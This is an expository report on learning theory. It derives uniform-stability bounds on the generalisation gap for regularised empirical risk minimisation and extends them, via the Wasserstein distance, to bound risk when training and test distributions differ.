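# Algorithmic stability bounds for regularised learning when training and test distributions differ

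## What is the generalisation gap, and what changes when test data come from another distribution?

A learning algorithm takes a finite set of examples and returns a model. The generalisation gap is the difference between that model's average loss on new examples and its average loss on the examples that trained it. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of such algorithms, has mostly assumed that both sets of examples come from the same distribution. This assumption often fails in practice. For example, one hospital may train a diagnostic model on images from its own scanner, and another may use the model on images from a different scanner. The mismatch adds a second error, which has different causes and remedies from the gap. This report explains what theory can guarantee about both errors for regularised learners, a widely used family of algorithms, using a property called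 algorithmic stability.

### Loss, risk and the gap

An example is a pair z = (x, y), an input x (an email, perhaps) and a label y (spam or not). A model is a list of numbers w, and the loss ℓ(w, z) is a non-negative number that measures how badly the model w does on the example z. The training distribution P generates the sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ), which consists of n independent draws. The risk of a model is its expected loss on a fresh draw from P, and its empirical risk is its average loss on S:

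R_P(w) = E[ℓ(w, z)] for z drawn from P

R_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, zᵢ)

We can compute R_S from the data, but we can't compute R_P because P is unknown. If w_S is the model that the learner returns from the sample S, the generalisation gap is R_P(w_S) − R_S(w_S). A positive gap means that the model's training loss is lower than its expected loss under P.

The excess risk is R_P(w_S) minus the lowest risk that any allowed model attains on P, whereas the generalisation gap subtracts the model's own training loss. A model can have a tiny gap and a large excess risk. For example, a model chosen without using the training data has no gap on average, but it may perform poorly on P.

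The learner in question is regularised empirical risk minimisation. It returns the w that minimises

R_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w and the regularisation strength λ > 0 sets the price of a large model. Conventions differ here and the difference matters for constants. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, write the penalty without the half, as λ‖w‖², so a λ in their formulas corresponds to λ/2 in the notation used here.

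### Why training loss is too low, even without a shift

If we fix a model before seeing any data, its generalisation gap is zero on average. The training examples are drawn from the distribution that defines the risk, so their average loss is an unbiased estimate of it. The average gap need not be zero when we use the data to choose the model. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, attribute this to using the same sample to choose the model and then to evaluate it.

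A toy case shows the size of the effect. Let the input x always be 1, let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the model be a single number w, used as the prediction, with loss (w − y)². The risk is R_P(w) = w² + 1, so the best model is w = 0, with risk 1. Without a penalty, the learner returns the average of the sample labels.

When n = 2, the two labels agree half the time. The learner then returns +1 or −1, and its training loss is 0 while its risk is 2. The other half of the time, the labels differ, the learner returns 0, and its training loss and risk are both 1. Averaged over samples, the training loss is 0.5 and the risk is 1.5. For general n, the averages are 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n, so the average gap is 2/n.

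In this example the average excess risk is 1/n, which is smaller than the gap. For any learner that minimises training loss, the average excess risk is at most the average gap, because the returned model w_S has a training loss no higher than the best model's, and the best model's training loss equals its risk on average. The average training loss of w_S is therefore at most the lowest attainable risk. This makes a bound on the gap useful even to someone who cares only about excess risk. With a penalty, the same argument holds with an extra term in the bound, because the penalty pulls the model towards zero even when the best model is elsewhere.

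The penalty also narrows the average gap in the toy case, from 2/n to 1/n when λ = 2, because the learner then returns half the average label.

Some cases are much worse. In *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, Devroye and Wagner (1979) considered a rule that labels a point by a vote among the training points within distance r of it. If r is smaller than the distance between any two training points, each training point is the only voter on its own label, so the training error is zero whatever the rule's true error.

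### The second error

Now suppose that the model, once trained, meets examples from a target distribution Q. The quantity of interest becomes R_Q(w_S), the expected loss on a fresh example from Q, and the target gap splits into two parts:

R_Q(w_S) − R_S(w_S) = [R_P(w_S) − R_S(w_S)] + [R_Q(w_S) − R_P(w_S)]

The first bracket is the ordinary generalisation gap, and the second is the difference caused by the change in distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also isolates this second term.

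In the toy case, let Q be P with every label moved up by one, so that y is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Then R_Q(w) = (w − 1)² + 1. The best target model is w = 1, and the learner, which sees only data from P, keeps returning values near 0. Without a penalty, the averages over samples are these:

| n | training loss | risk on P | risk on Q | gap on P | target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
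| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 1000 | 0.999 | 1.001 | 2.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |

More training data remove the ordinary generalisation gap, but the part caused by the change in distribution stays at 1. The regularisation penalty does not change that part in this example either.

General bounds show the same pattern. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess risk of plain empirical risk minimisation on the target distribution. They call this quantity "generalization error", a term that other authors use for the risk or for the gap. Their bound has a statistical term that falls like 1/√n and a shift term that is proportional to the Wasserstein distance between P and Q and does not contain n. The Wasserstein distance is, roughly, the average distance that probability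 mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. They also give an example with no sampling error. The loss is |1 − wz|, with w between 0 and 1, and every training example is exactly z = 1, so the learner returns w = 1 with zero training loss however many examples it sees. If the target examples all sit at 1 + s for some s > 0, this model has loss s on each of them, while w = 1/(1 + s) would have zero loss.

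The second error can be zero, however, or even negative when Q is easier than P. For example, if every target label in the toy case were 0, the model w = 0 would have risk 1 on P and risk 0 on Q. In some problems, enough training data also remove the excess risk on Q, for instance when the rule linking inputs to labels is the same under both distributions, the allowed models include that rule, and the training inputs cover the target inputs. Whether this happens depends on the kind of shift.

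### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution over inputs and labels factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y). Distribution shifts are usually named after the factor that changes, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which studies models that predict student performance.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule P(y|x) stays the same. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) describe a spam filter trained on a corporate mailbox and then installed on a home computer. What counts as spam is the same, but private mail looks different from professional mail, so the filter may well discard much of it.

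Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. In medical diagnosis, for example, an illness may become ten times more common while patients who have it show the same symptoms as before.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) itself, so the same input can need a different label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives as examples the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States, and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which vary over time. This shift is especially awkward for supervised learning because P(y|x) is what the learner is trying to estimate. Definitions differ slightly, in that the study of student models requires P(x) to stay fixed while Zhao holds nothing fixed.

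These categories can overlap. In the toy case, the same input has different labels under P and Q, which is concept shift. Because there is only one possible input, the case also meets the definition of label shift.

Zhao gives a short proof that no method can handle every shift. Suppose some region of inputs has probability zero under P and positive probability under Q, and that two target problems differ only in having opposite labels in that region. The training data are the same for both problems, so the learner returns the same model, which must be wrong in that region for at least one of them. Any guarantee about Q must therefore assume some relation between P and Q or include a term for how far apart they are.

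### Two conditions on the loss

A charge of that kind makes sense only if the loss cannot jump when an example moves a little. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest rate at which it can change, and the loss has two of them, one for moving the model and one for moving the example:

|ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w′, z)| ≤ L_w ‖w − w′‖ and |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w, z′)| ≤ L_z ‖z − z′‖

For the absolute loss |w − y|, L_w and L_z both equal 1. The squared loss of the toy case has no finite constant over all numbers, because its slope 2|w − y| grows without limit. But if w lies between −1 and 1 and y between −1 and 2, the slope is at most 6, so both constants are finite. L_w bounds how much the loss changes when the model changes slightly, which a stability argument needs. L_z bounds the difference in risk between P and Q in terms of the distance between them.

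Strong convexity is a guarantee of curvature. A function F is λ-strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangents by at least a quadratic amount:

F(w′) ≥ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(w′ − w) + (λ/2)‖w′ − w‖²

The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is λ-strongly convex, and adding a convex training loss cannot reduce the curvature. The tangent is flat at the minimum, so moving a distance d from the minimiser raises the regularised objective by at least (λ/2)d². The factor of 1/2 makes the penalty's curvature equal to the regularisation strength λ.

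Curvature limits how far the learned model moves when one training example changes. As Zhao explains, a small change in one summand can move the minimiser of a nearly flat objective a long way. In the toy case, replacing one label −1 by +1 moves the learned model by 4/(n(2 + λ)), where 2 + λ is the curvature of the whole objective. This shift shrinks as the number of examples n or the penalty λ grows.

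### Bounding the gap by the class or by the algorithm

There are two broad ways to bound the generalisation gap. The older one considers the set of models that the learner could return. If the set has N members, then with high probability every member has a gap of order at most √(log N / n), including the one the learner picks. For infinite sets, a measure of richness replaces log N. The best known is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the set of models can label in every possible way. These bounds hold however the learner picks a model, but they give no useful guarantee when the set is rich enough to fit any labels, even if the learner in fact chooses conservatively within it. The other approach ignores the size of the set and considers how much the algorithm's output changes when one training example changes. If one example can hardly affect the model,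 the model cannot be closely tailored to that example, so its loss there is a nearly unbiased estimate of its loss on new examples from the same distribution.

Bousquet and Elisseeff trace the first quantitative results of this second kind to Devroye, Rogers and Wagner in the 1970s. The natural test case was the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a point by its closest training points. Its VC dimension is infinite, so the class-based theory gives no useful bound, yet dropping one example changes its predictions only in a small neighbourhood of that example. In 1979, Devroye and Wagner studied the deleted estimate of the error, now better known as leave-one-out, which removes each example in turn, trains on the rest, tests on the removed example, and averages the n results. They proved that the mean squared difference between this estimate and the true error is at most 1/(2n) plus three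 times the probability that dropping one example changes the label of a fresh point.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 paper gave the subject its present form by introducing uniform stability, which limits the effect that one training example can have on the loss at any test point, for any training sample. They showed that regularised learners satisfy this condition, with the limit controlled by the regularisation strength. The condition is demanding. The nearest-neighbour rule satisfies it only trivially under the absolute loss, and they remark that a learner must depart significantly from plain minimisation of training error to be stable in this sense. Later work extended the idea to stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains most large models. In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the last logarithmic factor in n from the stability term of the bound that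 holds with high probability for a single sample.

Bounds on the average over samples are simpler, and they are enough to state the problem under distribution shift. The learner trains on n examples from P and returns a model w_S, which is then tested on Q. The problem is to bound how much worse w_S can do on Q than the best model for Q, on average over samples.

E_S[R_Q(w_S)] − min_w R_Q(w)

In the toy case without a penalty, the answer is exactly 1 + 1/n. In general we don't know P or Q well enough to calculate it, so we look for an upper bound in terms of n, λ, the two Lipschitz constants, the size of the best target model and the distance between P and Q.

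## How does uniform stability limit the gap for a regularised learner?

Part of that upper bound does not depend on the target distribution Q, because the generalisation gap exists even if Q equals P. For regularised empirical risk minimisation with a convex loss, the average gap is at most 2L_w²/(λn), however many parameters the model has. The proof shows separately that any stable algorithm has a small average gap and that the penalty makes the learner stable.

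### The definition

Take a sample S of n examples and replace one of them, zᵢ, by some other example z′. Call the new sample S′, and let A(S) and A(S′) be the models that the algorithm A returns from the two samples. The uniform stability of A is

β = sup |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)|

where the supremum, the smallest number that no case exceeds, runs over every sample S, every position i, every replacement z′ and every test point z. No distribution appears in this definition. The sample may be one that P would almost never generate, and the test point may be one that P cannot generate at all. A value of β is therefore a property of the algorithm and the loss alone. It depends on n, and in the useful cases it shrinks like 1/n.

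Bousquet and Elisseeff originally defined stability by removing an example instead of replacing it. An algorithm with stability β under removal has stability at most 2β under replacement, because S and S′ become the same smaller sample when the i-th example is removed from each. Many of the factor-of-two discrepancies in this literature come from this difference in definitions.

Estimating a mean is a simple case. In the lecture-notes chapter *Algorithmic Stability*, Zhang takes data vectors of length at most B and uses the loss ½‖z − w‖² with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². The learner returns the sample mean divided by 1 + λ. Replacing one data point moves this model by at most 2B/((1 + λ)n) and changes the loss at any test point by at most 6B²/((1 + λ)n). With B = 1, λ = 0 and n = 1,000 data points, the loss changes by at most 0.006. The learner is stable even without a penalty because the squared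 loss is itself curved.

The choice of loss also matters. Suppose the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one (the 0–1 loss). If replacing a training example can flip even one prediction, the loss there changes by 1, so β is 1 unless the classifier ignores its data. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by measuring stability with a graded loss, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x), which is never smaller than the 0–1 loss.

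### Swapping a training point for a fresh one

We can link stability to the gap only by renaming variables. Let S be a sample drawn from P, let z′ be another example drawn independently from P, and let S′ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′ for a fixed position i.

The sample S does not contain z′, so the expected loss of A(S) at z′ is its risk:

E[R_P(A(S))] = E[ℓ(A(S), z′)]

The training loss of A(S) at zᵢ is the loss of a model at a point that sits in position i of its own training sample. The loss of A(S′) at z′ fits the same description. All n + 1 examples are independent draws from P, so exchanging the names zᵢ and z′ leaves every expectation as it was:

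E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(S′), z′)]

Averaging this over the n positions gives the expected training loss. Subtracting it from the expected risk gives

E[R_P(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S′), z′)]

where S′ depends on i. Each term on the right compares, at a single test point, two models whose training samples differ in one example. Uniform stability limits each term to between −β and β, and so

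|E[R_P(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))]| ≤ β

Every step before the last is an equality, so the average gap equals the average amount by which including a point in the sample lowers the loss at that point. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) conclude in *Understanding Machine Learning* that a learner avoids overfitting if and only if it is stable in this averaged sense, which is a weaker condition than uniform stability.

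In the toy case from the introduction, which has labels ±1 and no penalty, β is almost four times the average gap of 2/n. Replacing one training label with a fresh one changes nothing half the time, because the two labels are equal. The other half of the time, the swap moves the model by 2/n towards the fresh label and lowers the loss there by 4/n on average. The mean of the two cases is 2/n, which equals the gap. Uniform stability uses the worst case instead. If all the labels are −1 and one becomes +1, the model moves from −1 to −1 + 2/n, and its loss at the label +1 falls by 8/n − 4/n².

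The argument does not use convexity, so it also works if A returns decision trees. It does require the training points and the fresh point to be independent draws from one distribution. If the fresh point came from Q, swapping it with a training point would change the expectation, and the proof would fail. The result bounds only the average gap over samples, so a guarantee for a single training run needs a further argument and an extra term.

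### Why the penalty makes the learner stable

Let F_S(w) = R_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² be the regularised objective, and let the models w_S and w_S′ minimise F_S and F_S′. We want to show that these models are close together.

The first assumption is that the loss is convex in w. Each objective is then λ-strongly convex, and since each model minimises its own objective,

F_S(w_S′) − F_S(w_S) ≥ (λ/2)‖w_S′ − w_S‖²

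F_S′(w_S) − F_S′(w_S′) ≥ (λ/2)‖w_S′ − w_S‖²

Now add the two lines. On the left, the penalties cancel, and so do the losses on the n − 1 examples that the samples share. Only zᵢ and z′ remain:

(1/n)[ℓ(w_S′, zᵢ) − ℓ(w_S, zᵢ)] + (1/n)[ℓ(w_S, z′) − ℓ(w_S′, z′)] ≥ λ‖w_S′ − w_S‖²

The second assumption is that the loss changes at a rate of at most L_w when the model moves. Each bracket is then at most L_w‖w_S′ − w_S‖, so the left side is at most (2L_w/n)‖w_S′ − w_S‖. Dividing by the distance gives

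‖w_S′ − w_S‖ ≤ 2L_w/(λn)

and using the Lipschitz condition once more, at an arbitrary test point, gives

β ≤ 2L_w²/(λn)

The penalty acts like a spring of stiffness λ, and each example pulls on the model with a force of at most L_w/n. Replacing one example changes the total force by at most 2L_w/n, so the model moves by at most 2L_w/(λn).

Learners are often restricted to a convex set of models, such as all w with ‖w‖ ≤ B. The minimiser may then lie on the edge of the set, where the tangent to the objective may not be flat. But the objective can't slope downwards from the minimiser towards any other allowed model, because a short step in that direction would stay inside the convex set and give a lower value than the minimum. Both quadratic inequalities therefore still hold between allowed models, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

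Capping ‖w‖ at some B often helps, because it lowers L_w for losses such as the squared loss. Suppose the loss is (w·x − y)², with inputs of length at most 1 and labels between −1 and 1. Without a cap, we know only that w_S does at least as well as w = 0 on the regularised objective, so ‖w_S‖ ≤ √(2/λ). At λ = 0.01 this allows a length of 14 and an L_w of about 30. With B = 2, L_w is at most 6, and since the bound on β is proportional to L_w², it is about 25 times smaller. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives another bound for such losses. If the gradient of a non-negative convex loss is itself Lipschitz in w with constant H, and λ ≥ 4H/n, the average gap is at most 96H/(λn) times the average training loss. The constant is large, but the bound is good when the learner fits its data almost perfectly.

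The constant in 2L_w²/(λn) varies between sources. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn) for removal with the penalty λ‖w‖², where σ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the prediction and κ bounds the size of the inputs. Halving their λ and doubling the resulting bound to allow for replacement gives the bound above, with L_w = σκ. The textbook's argument uses only one of the two quadratic inequalities and gives 4L_w²/(λn) after conversion. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gives the same constant. Zhang's notes define stability by replacement but use the constant for removal, so their bound for linear models is too small by a factor of two.

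### From the gap to excess risk

A heavy penalty raises the training loss. To see by how much, compare the learner with any fixed model w*, for instance the best one for P. Since w_S minimises the regularised objective,

R_S(w_S) ≤ R_S(w_S) + (λ/2)‖w_S‖² ≤ R_S(w*) + (λ/2)‖w*‖²

Now average over samples. As in the argument without a penalty, the average training loss of w* is its risk R_P(w*). The left side falls short of the learner's expected risk by the average gap, which is at most 2L_w²/(λn). Together these give

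E[R_P(w_S)] − R_P(w*) ≤ (λ/2)‖w*‖² + 2L_w²/(λn)

The first part is the penalty cost, and the rest is the stability term. Raising λ increases the penalty cost and reduces the stability term, so there is a best value in between. If we know that ‖w*‖ ≤ B, the right side is smallest at

λ = 2L_w/(B√n)

where both parts equal L_wB/√n and the bound is

E[R_P(w_S)] − R_P(w*) ≤ 2L_wB/√n

The best λ shrinks only like 1/√n as the sample size n grows. The penalty term would not vanish if λ were constant, nor would the stability term if λ shrank like 1/n.

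Suppose L_w = 1, B = 2 and n = 10,000. This would fit a linear classifier with the hinge loss and inputs of length at most 1. The best choice is λ = 0.01. Replacing one of the 10,000 examples then moves the model by at most 0.02 and changes the loss at any point by at most 0.02. The penalty cost is also 0.02, for a total of 0.04. Other values of λ give these bounds:

| λ | penalty cost | stability term | bound on excess risk |
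|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.202 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.202 |

If λ is off from its best value by a factor of two, the bound grows by a quarter, and if it is off by a factor of ten, the bound becomes five times as large. This is reassuring because we rarely know the length of w*. The textbook recommends tuning λ on held-out data.

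The model w = 0, which needs no data, has excess risk at most L_wB = 2. The bound falls below this as soon as n exceeds 4, but it then shrinks slowly. Halving it takes four times the data, so getting from 0.04 to 0.01 would take 160,000 examples in total.

### Where arguments from class size fail

The dimension of w does not appear in 2L_wB/√n. Stability is not needed to avoid dependence on dimension in ordinary linear prediction, where the loss depends on w only through w·x. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that when the inputs and the models have bounded length, training loss is close to risk for all the models at once, regardless of dimension. Stability adds something new for convex losses that depend on w in more complicated ways.

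They consider the problem of finding the centre of a cloud of points when some coordinates are missing. A model is a vector w of length at most 1 in d dimensions. An example is a point x together with a mask that hides some of its coordinates, and the loss is the distance between w and x measured on the visible coordinates. Suppose x is always zero and each mask hides each coordinate with probability 1/2. Then the best model is w = 0, which has zero loss.

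The probability that all n masks hide a given coordinate is 2⁻ⁿ. If d is larger than 2ⁿ, for example with 10 examples and 1,025 dimensions, then with probability above 0.63 the masks all hide at least one coordinate. The model that is 1 on such a coordinate and 0 elsewhere has zero training loss, the same as the best model, but its risk is 1/2. A learner that only minimises training loss could return either model.

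Breaking ties sensibly does not solve this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show why by adding to the loss a small term, 0.01 Σⱼ 2⁻ʲ(wⱼ − 1)², which draws every coordinate slightly towards 1, and by letting the number of dimensions be infinite. The training loss then has a single minimiser, but its risk is at least 1/2 however large the sample, while w = 0 has a risk of 0.01.

Regularised learning solves the same problem. The loss is convex with a Lipschitz constant of about 1, and B = 1, so the excess risk is at most about 2/√n, or 0.02 with 10,000 examples. If no example shows coordinate j, only the small added term and the penalty affect wⱼ. With λ = 0.02, they balance at wⱼ = 2⁻ʲ/(1 + 2⁻ʲ), which is about one in a million for the twentieth coordinate. Without the penalty, only the limit on the length of w restricts the coordinate.

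The class still contains the bad models, which have a gap of 1/2 at every sample size. Any bound that covers the whole class at once must therefore be at least 1/2, even though the regularised learner never returns those models. Shrinking the class by replacing the penalty with a hard cap ‖w‖ ≤ r doesn't help, because r would have to go to 0 when x is always zero and to 1 when x is always a fixed unit vector. No cap works for every distribution, but the penalty with λ = 2/√n does.

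This construction needs an unrealistically large number of dimensions, more than 2ⁿ. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) reduces the number to 6n. It uses a set of at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors in d dimensions, each at least 60 degrees from every other. Each data example is a random subset that includes each vector with probability 1/2. The loss of w on an example is the largest inner product of w with a vector in the subset, or 1/2 if that is larger. If n ≤ d/6, the probability that some vector appears in no training example is more than 1/2. As a model, that vector has a training loss of 1/2, which is the minimum, and a risk of 3/4. With 10,000 training examples and 60,000 parameters, a minimiser of training loss can therefore have an excess risk of 0.25, while the regularised learner's bound is 0.02. Feldman also shows that a penalty on the sum of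 the absolute values of the parameters does not help, because it lacks the curvature that the stability proof relies on.

Minimising the training loss without regularisation also works with enough data. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that about d/ε + 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, guarantee an excess risk of ε for every minimiser of the training loss. For d = 60,000 parameters and ε = 0.02, the d/ε term alone is three million examples, compared with 10,000 for the regularised learner.

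Feldman's construction leaves open whether a careful choice among the minimisers could succeed. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) shows that even the best choice can fail. It constructs a problem in 6n dimensions in which, with probability at least 1/2, every model whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant. The regularised learner avoids this failure by fitting the data slightly less well. Its training loss can exceed the minimum by up to (λ/2)B², which for the best λ is of order 1/√n, a larger gap than n^(−3/2). These are worst-case constructions, and they don't show that plain minimisation fails on a typical problem.

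### Stopping early

A learner can also be stable without any penalty if it stops training soon enough. Stochastic gradient descent picks one training example at a time and moves the model a short step in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, compared two runs with the same random picks on samples that differ in one example, and tracked the distance between the two models. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small, a step on a shared example never increases this distance. Each step has probability 1/n of using the altered example, in which case it adds at most twice the step size times L_w. The stability, averaged over the random picks, is therefore at most 2L_w²/n times the sum of the step sizes. This is the regularised learner's bound with the sum of the step sizes in place of 1/λ, so 10,000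 steps of size 0.01 give the same 0.02 as λ = 0.01 did above. The bound weakens as training continues, and Burla and Livni show that ordinary gradient descent, which uses the whole sample at every step, can indeed overfit. Once the number of steps times the step size reaches order n^(3/2), it overfits by a constant amount on some convex problems. If the penalty is part of the objective, however, Hardt and colleagues' bound for stochastic gradient descent is 2L²/(λn) however long the training lasts, where L is now the largest slope of the loss and penalty together.

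## How does the Wasserstein distance enter the bound on target risk?

The bounds so far are on the risk under the training distribution P. To bound the risk under the target distribution Q, we also need to limit how much a model's risk can change when the data come from Q instead of P. If the loss changes gradually as an example moves, the Wasserstein distance between P and Q provides this limit. Adding the limit to the stability bound gives a bound on the target risk.

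### Moving one distribution onto another

Picture P and Q as two heaps of sand of equal mass, spread over the same ground. A transport plan fixes how much sand goes from each place to each other place. In the language of probability the plan is a coupling, a joint distribution of a pair (Z, Z′) in which Z alone follows P and Z′ alone follows Q. The cost of a coupling is the average distance between Z and Z′, and W1 is the lowest cost over all couplings:

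W1(P, Q) = inf E‖Z − Z′‖

Suppose P puts half its mass at 0 and half at 3, while Q puts half at 1 and half at 2. The transport plan with the smallest average distance sends the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 3 to 2, so all the mass moves a distance of 1. Sending 0 to 2 and 3 to 1 would give an average distance of 2, and splitting each half equally between the two destinations would give 1.5. So W1(P, Q) = 1, although both distributions have mean 1.5.

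The same number has another description that does not mention transport. Call a function f 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. Then

W1(P, Q) = sup (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]), over all 1-Lipschitz f

This dual form is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), Kantorovich and Rubinstein first proved it for distributions on a closed and bounded region. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) cites a version for a very broad class of spaces, including every space in this report.

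We can read f as a price list. A haulier charges f(z) to collect a unit of sand at z and refunds f(z′) on delivering it to z′. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, the net price of a trip never exceeds its length, so the haulier's income E_P[f] − E_Q[f] cannot exceed the average distance the sand travels under any plan. The harder half of the theorem is that f can be chosen to make the income equal to the smallest such average, or as close to it as we like. In the example, f(z) = |z − 1.5| achieves equality. The haulier charges 1.5 per unit at both 0 and 3, refunds 0.5 at both 1 and 2, and earns 1.

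### From distance to risk

Fix a model w and treat its loss as a function of the example alone. This function changes at a rate of at most L_z. For any coupling of P and Q,

R_Q(w) − R_P(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z′) − ℓ(w, Z)] ≤ L_z E‖Z − Z′‖

The left side does not depend on the coupling, so we may use the cheapest one. The same argument with P and Q exchanged limits the difference in the other direction, and so

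|R_Q(w) − R_P(w)| ≤ L_z W1(P, Q)

This proof uses only the easy half of the duality theorem. The hard half shows that no smaller bound holds for all L_z-Lipschitz functions, because the means of some change by exactly L_z W1(P, Q). A given model's loss may not be one of these functions, so its mean may change by less.

The shift inequality holds for every w at once, because the coupling does not depend on the model. It therefore applies to the learned model w_S for each individual sample, however the learner chose w_S, with no correction for the number of models that the learner could have returned. The training loss of w_S, by contrast, is a biased estimate of its risk because w_S depends on the sample.

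The formula depends on how distance is measured. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, also prove the inequality from couplings, but their transport cost behaves like a squared distance, so the result contains a square root. If the cost is exactly the squared distance, the bound is L_z W2(P, Q), where W2 is the square root of the lowest average squared distance. W2 is never smaller than W1 and can be much larger. For example, if P has all its mass at 0 and Q has 99% at 0 and 1% at 2, W1 is 0.02 and W2 is 0.2.

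### The bound on target excess risk

Suppose that the loss is convex in w, with Lipschitz constants L_w and L_z, and that the allowed models form a convex set. Let w_S minimise the average loss on n independent examples from P plus (λ/2)‖w‖², and let w_Q* be the allowed model with the lowest risk on Q. Then

E_S[R_Q(w_S)] − R_Q(w_Q*) ≤ (λ/2)‖w_Q*‖² + 2L_w²/(λn) + 2L_z W1(P, Q)

The right side consists of the penalty cost, the stability term and the shift term. The proof takes three moves.

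Begin with the learned model and go from Q to P. The shift inequality holds for w_S on every sample, so it also holds on average:

E_S[R_Q(w_S)] ≤ E_S[R_P(w_S)] + L_z W1(P, Q)

Next, stay on P and use stability. The excess-risk argument of the previous section compares the learner with any model that we fix before drawing the sample. We can therefore choose w_Q*, which depends on Q but not on S. It may be a poor model for P, but the argument never needed the comparison model to be good:

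E_S[R_P(w_S)] ≤ R_P(w_Q*) + (λ/2)‖w_Q*‖² + 2L_w²/(λn)

Finally, take the best target model back from P to Q:

R_P(w_Q*) ≤ R_Q(w_Q*) + L_z W1(P, Q)

Adding the three lines gives the theorem. When Q equals P, the shift term is zero and the theorem reduces to the earlier bound on excess risk.

We can replace w_Q* by any other fixed model w throughout, with R_Q(w) on the left. A shorter vector with slightly higher risk on Q may give a better guarantee for R_Q(w_S), because its penalty is smaller.

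The middle step can use a method other than stability. Villuendas and colleagues also go from Q to P and back, for problems with a finite set of possible decisions, but they control the sampling error with a union bound, which adds up the probabilities that each decision's training loss is misleading. With a million possible decisions, losses between −1 and 1 and 10,000 examples, their sampling term is about 0.12 for 95% of samples. This term grows with the logarithm of the number of decisions, whereas the stability term doesn't depend on the number of models.

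### One shift term or two

The factor of 2 in the shift term arises because two different models cross between P and Q. Their combined effect is the change in the mean of one function,

g(z) = ℓ(w_S, z) − ℓ(w_Q*, z)

when the data come from Q instead of P. Each loss changes at a rate of at most L_z, so g changes at a rate of at most 2L_z. For g to reach that rate, moving an example must raise one model's loss and lower the other's, both at full speed. If the two losses rise and fall together, much of the change cancels, and the bound overstates the effect of the shift.

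We can avoid one crossing by using w_P*, the best allowed model for P, as the comparison model on P. This gives

E_S[R_Q(w_S)] − R_Q(w_Q*) ≤ (λ/2)‖w_P*‖² + 2L_w²/(λn) + L_z W1(P, Q) + [R_P(w_P*) − R_Q(w_Q*)]

The bracket is the lowest risk attainable on P minus the lowest attainable on Q. Li and colleagues call it the environment gap, and their bound for plain empirical risk minimisation has this form, with a sampling term that depends on the richness of the class instead of on stability. Because w_P* is the best model for P,

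R_P(w_P*) ≤ R_P(w_Q*) ≤ R_Q(w_Q*) + L_z W1(P, Q)

so the environment gap is at most L_z W1(P, Q). *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* states the same fact in general: if all the losses share a Lipschitz constant, the lowest attainable risk moves by at most that constant times the distance. Apart from a possible difference in penalty cost, the version with the environment gap is therefore never worse than the one with 2L_z W1(P, Q). It is much better when the target problem is harder than the training problem, because the bracket is then negative. But using it requires some knowledge of the best risk on Q, and someone who knows only the distance has to use the factor of 2.

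A guarantee for the target gap is simpler. No best model appears in it, so there is only one crossing:

E_S[R_Q(w_S) − R_S(w_S)] ≤ β + L_z W1(P, Q)

This bound holds for any learner with uniform stability β, even one that does not minimise an objective. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) gives the part due to distribution shift on its own, but uses β for the Lipschitz constant. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) also bounds target risk with a stability condition and a term for the discrepancy between distributions. In that paper, however, stability refers to how much the average loss of one fixed model differs between two datasets.

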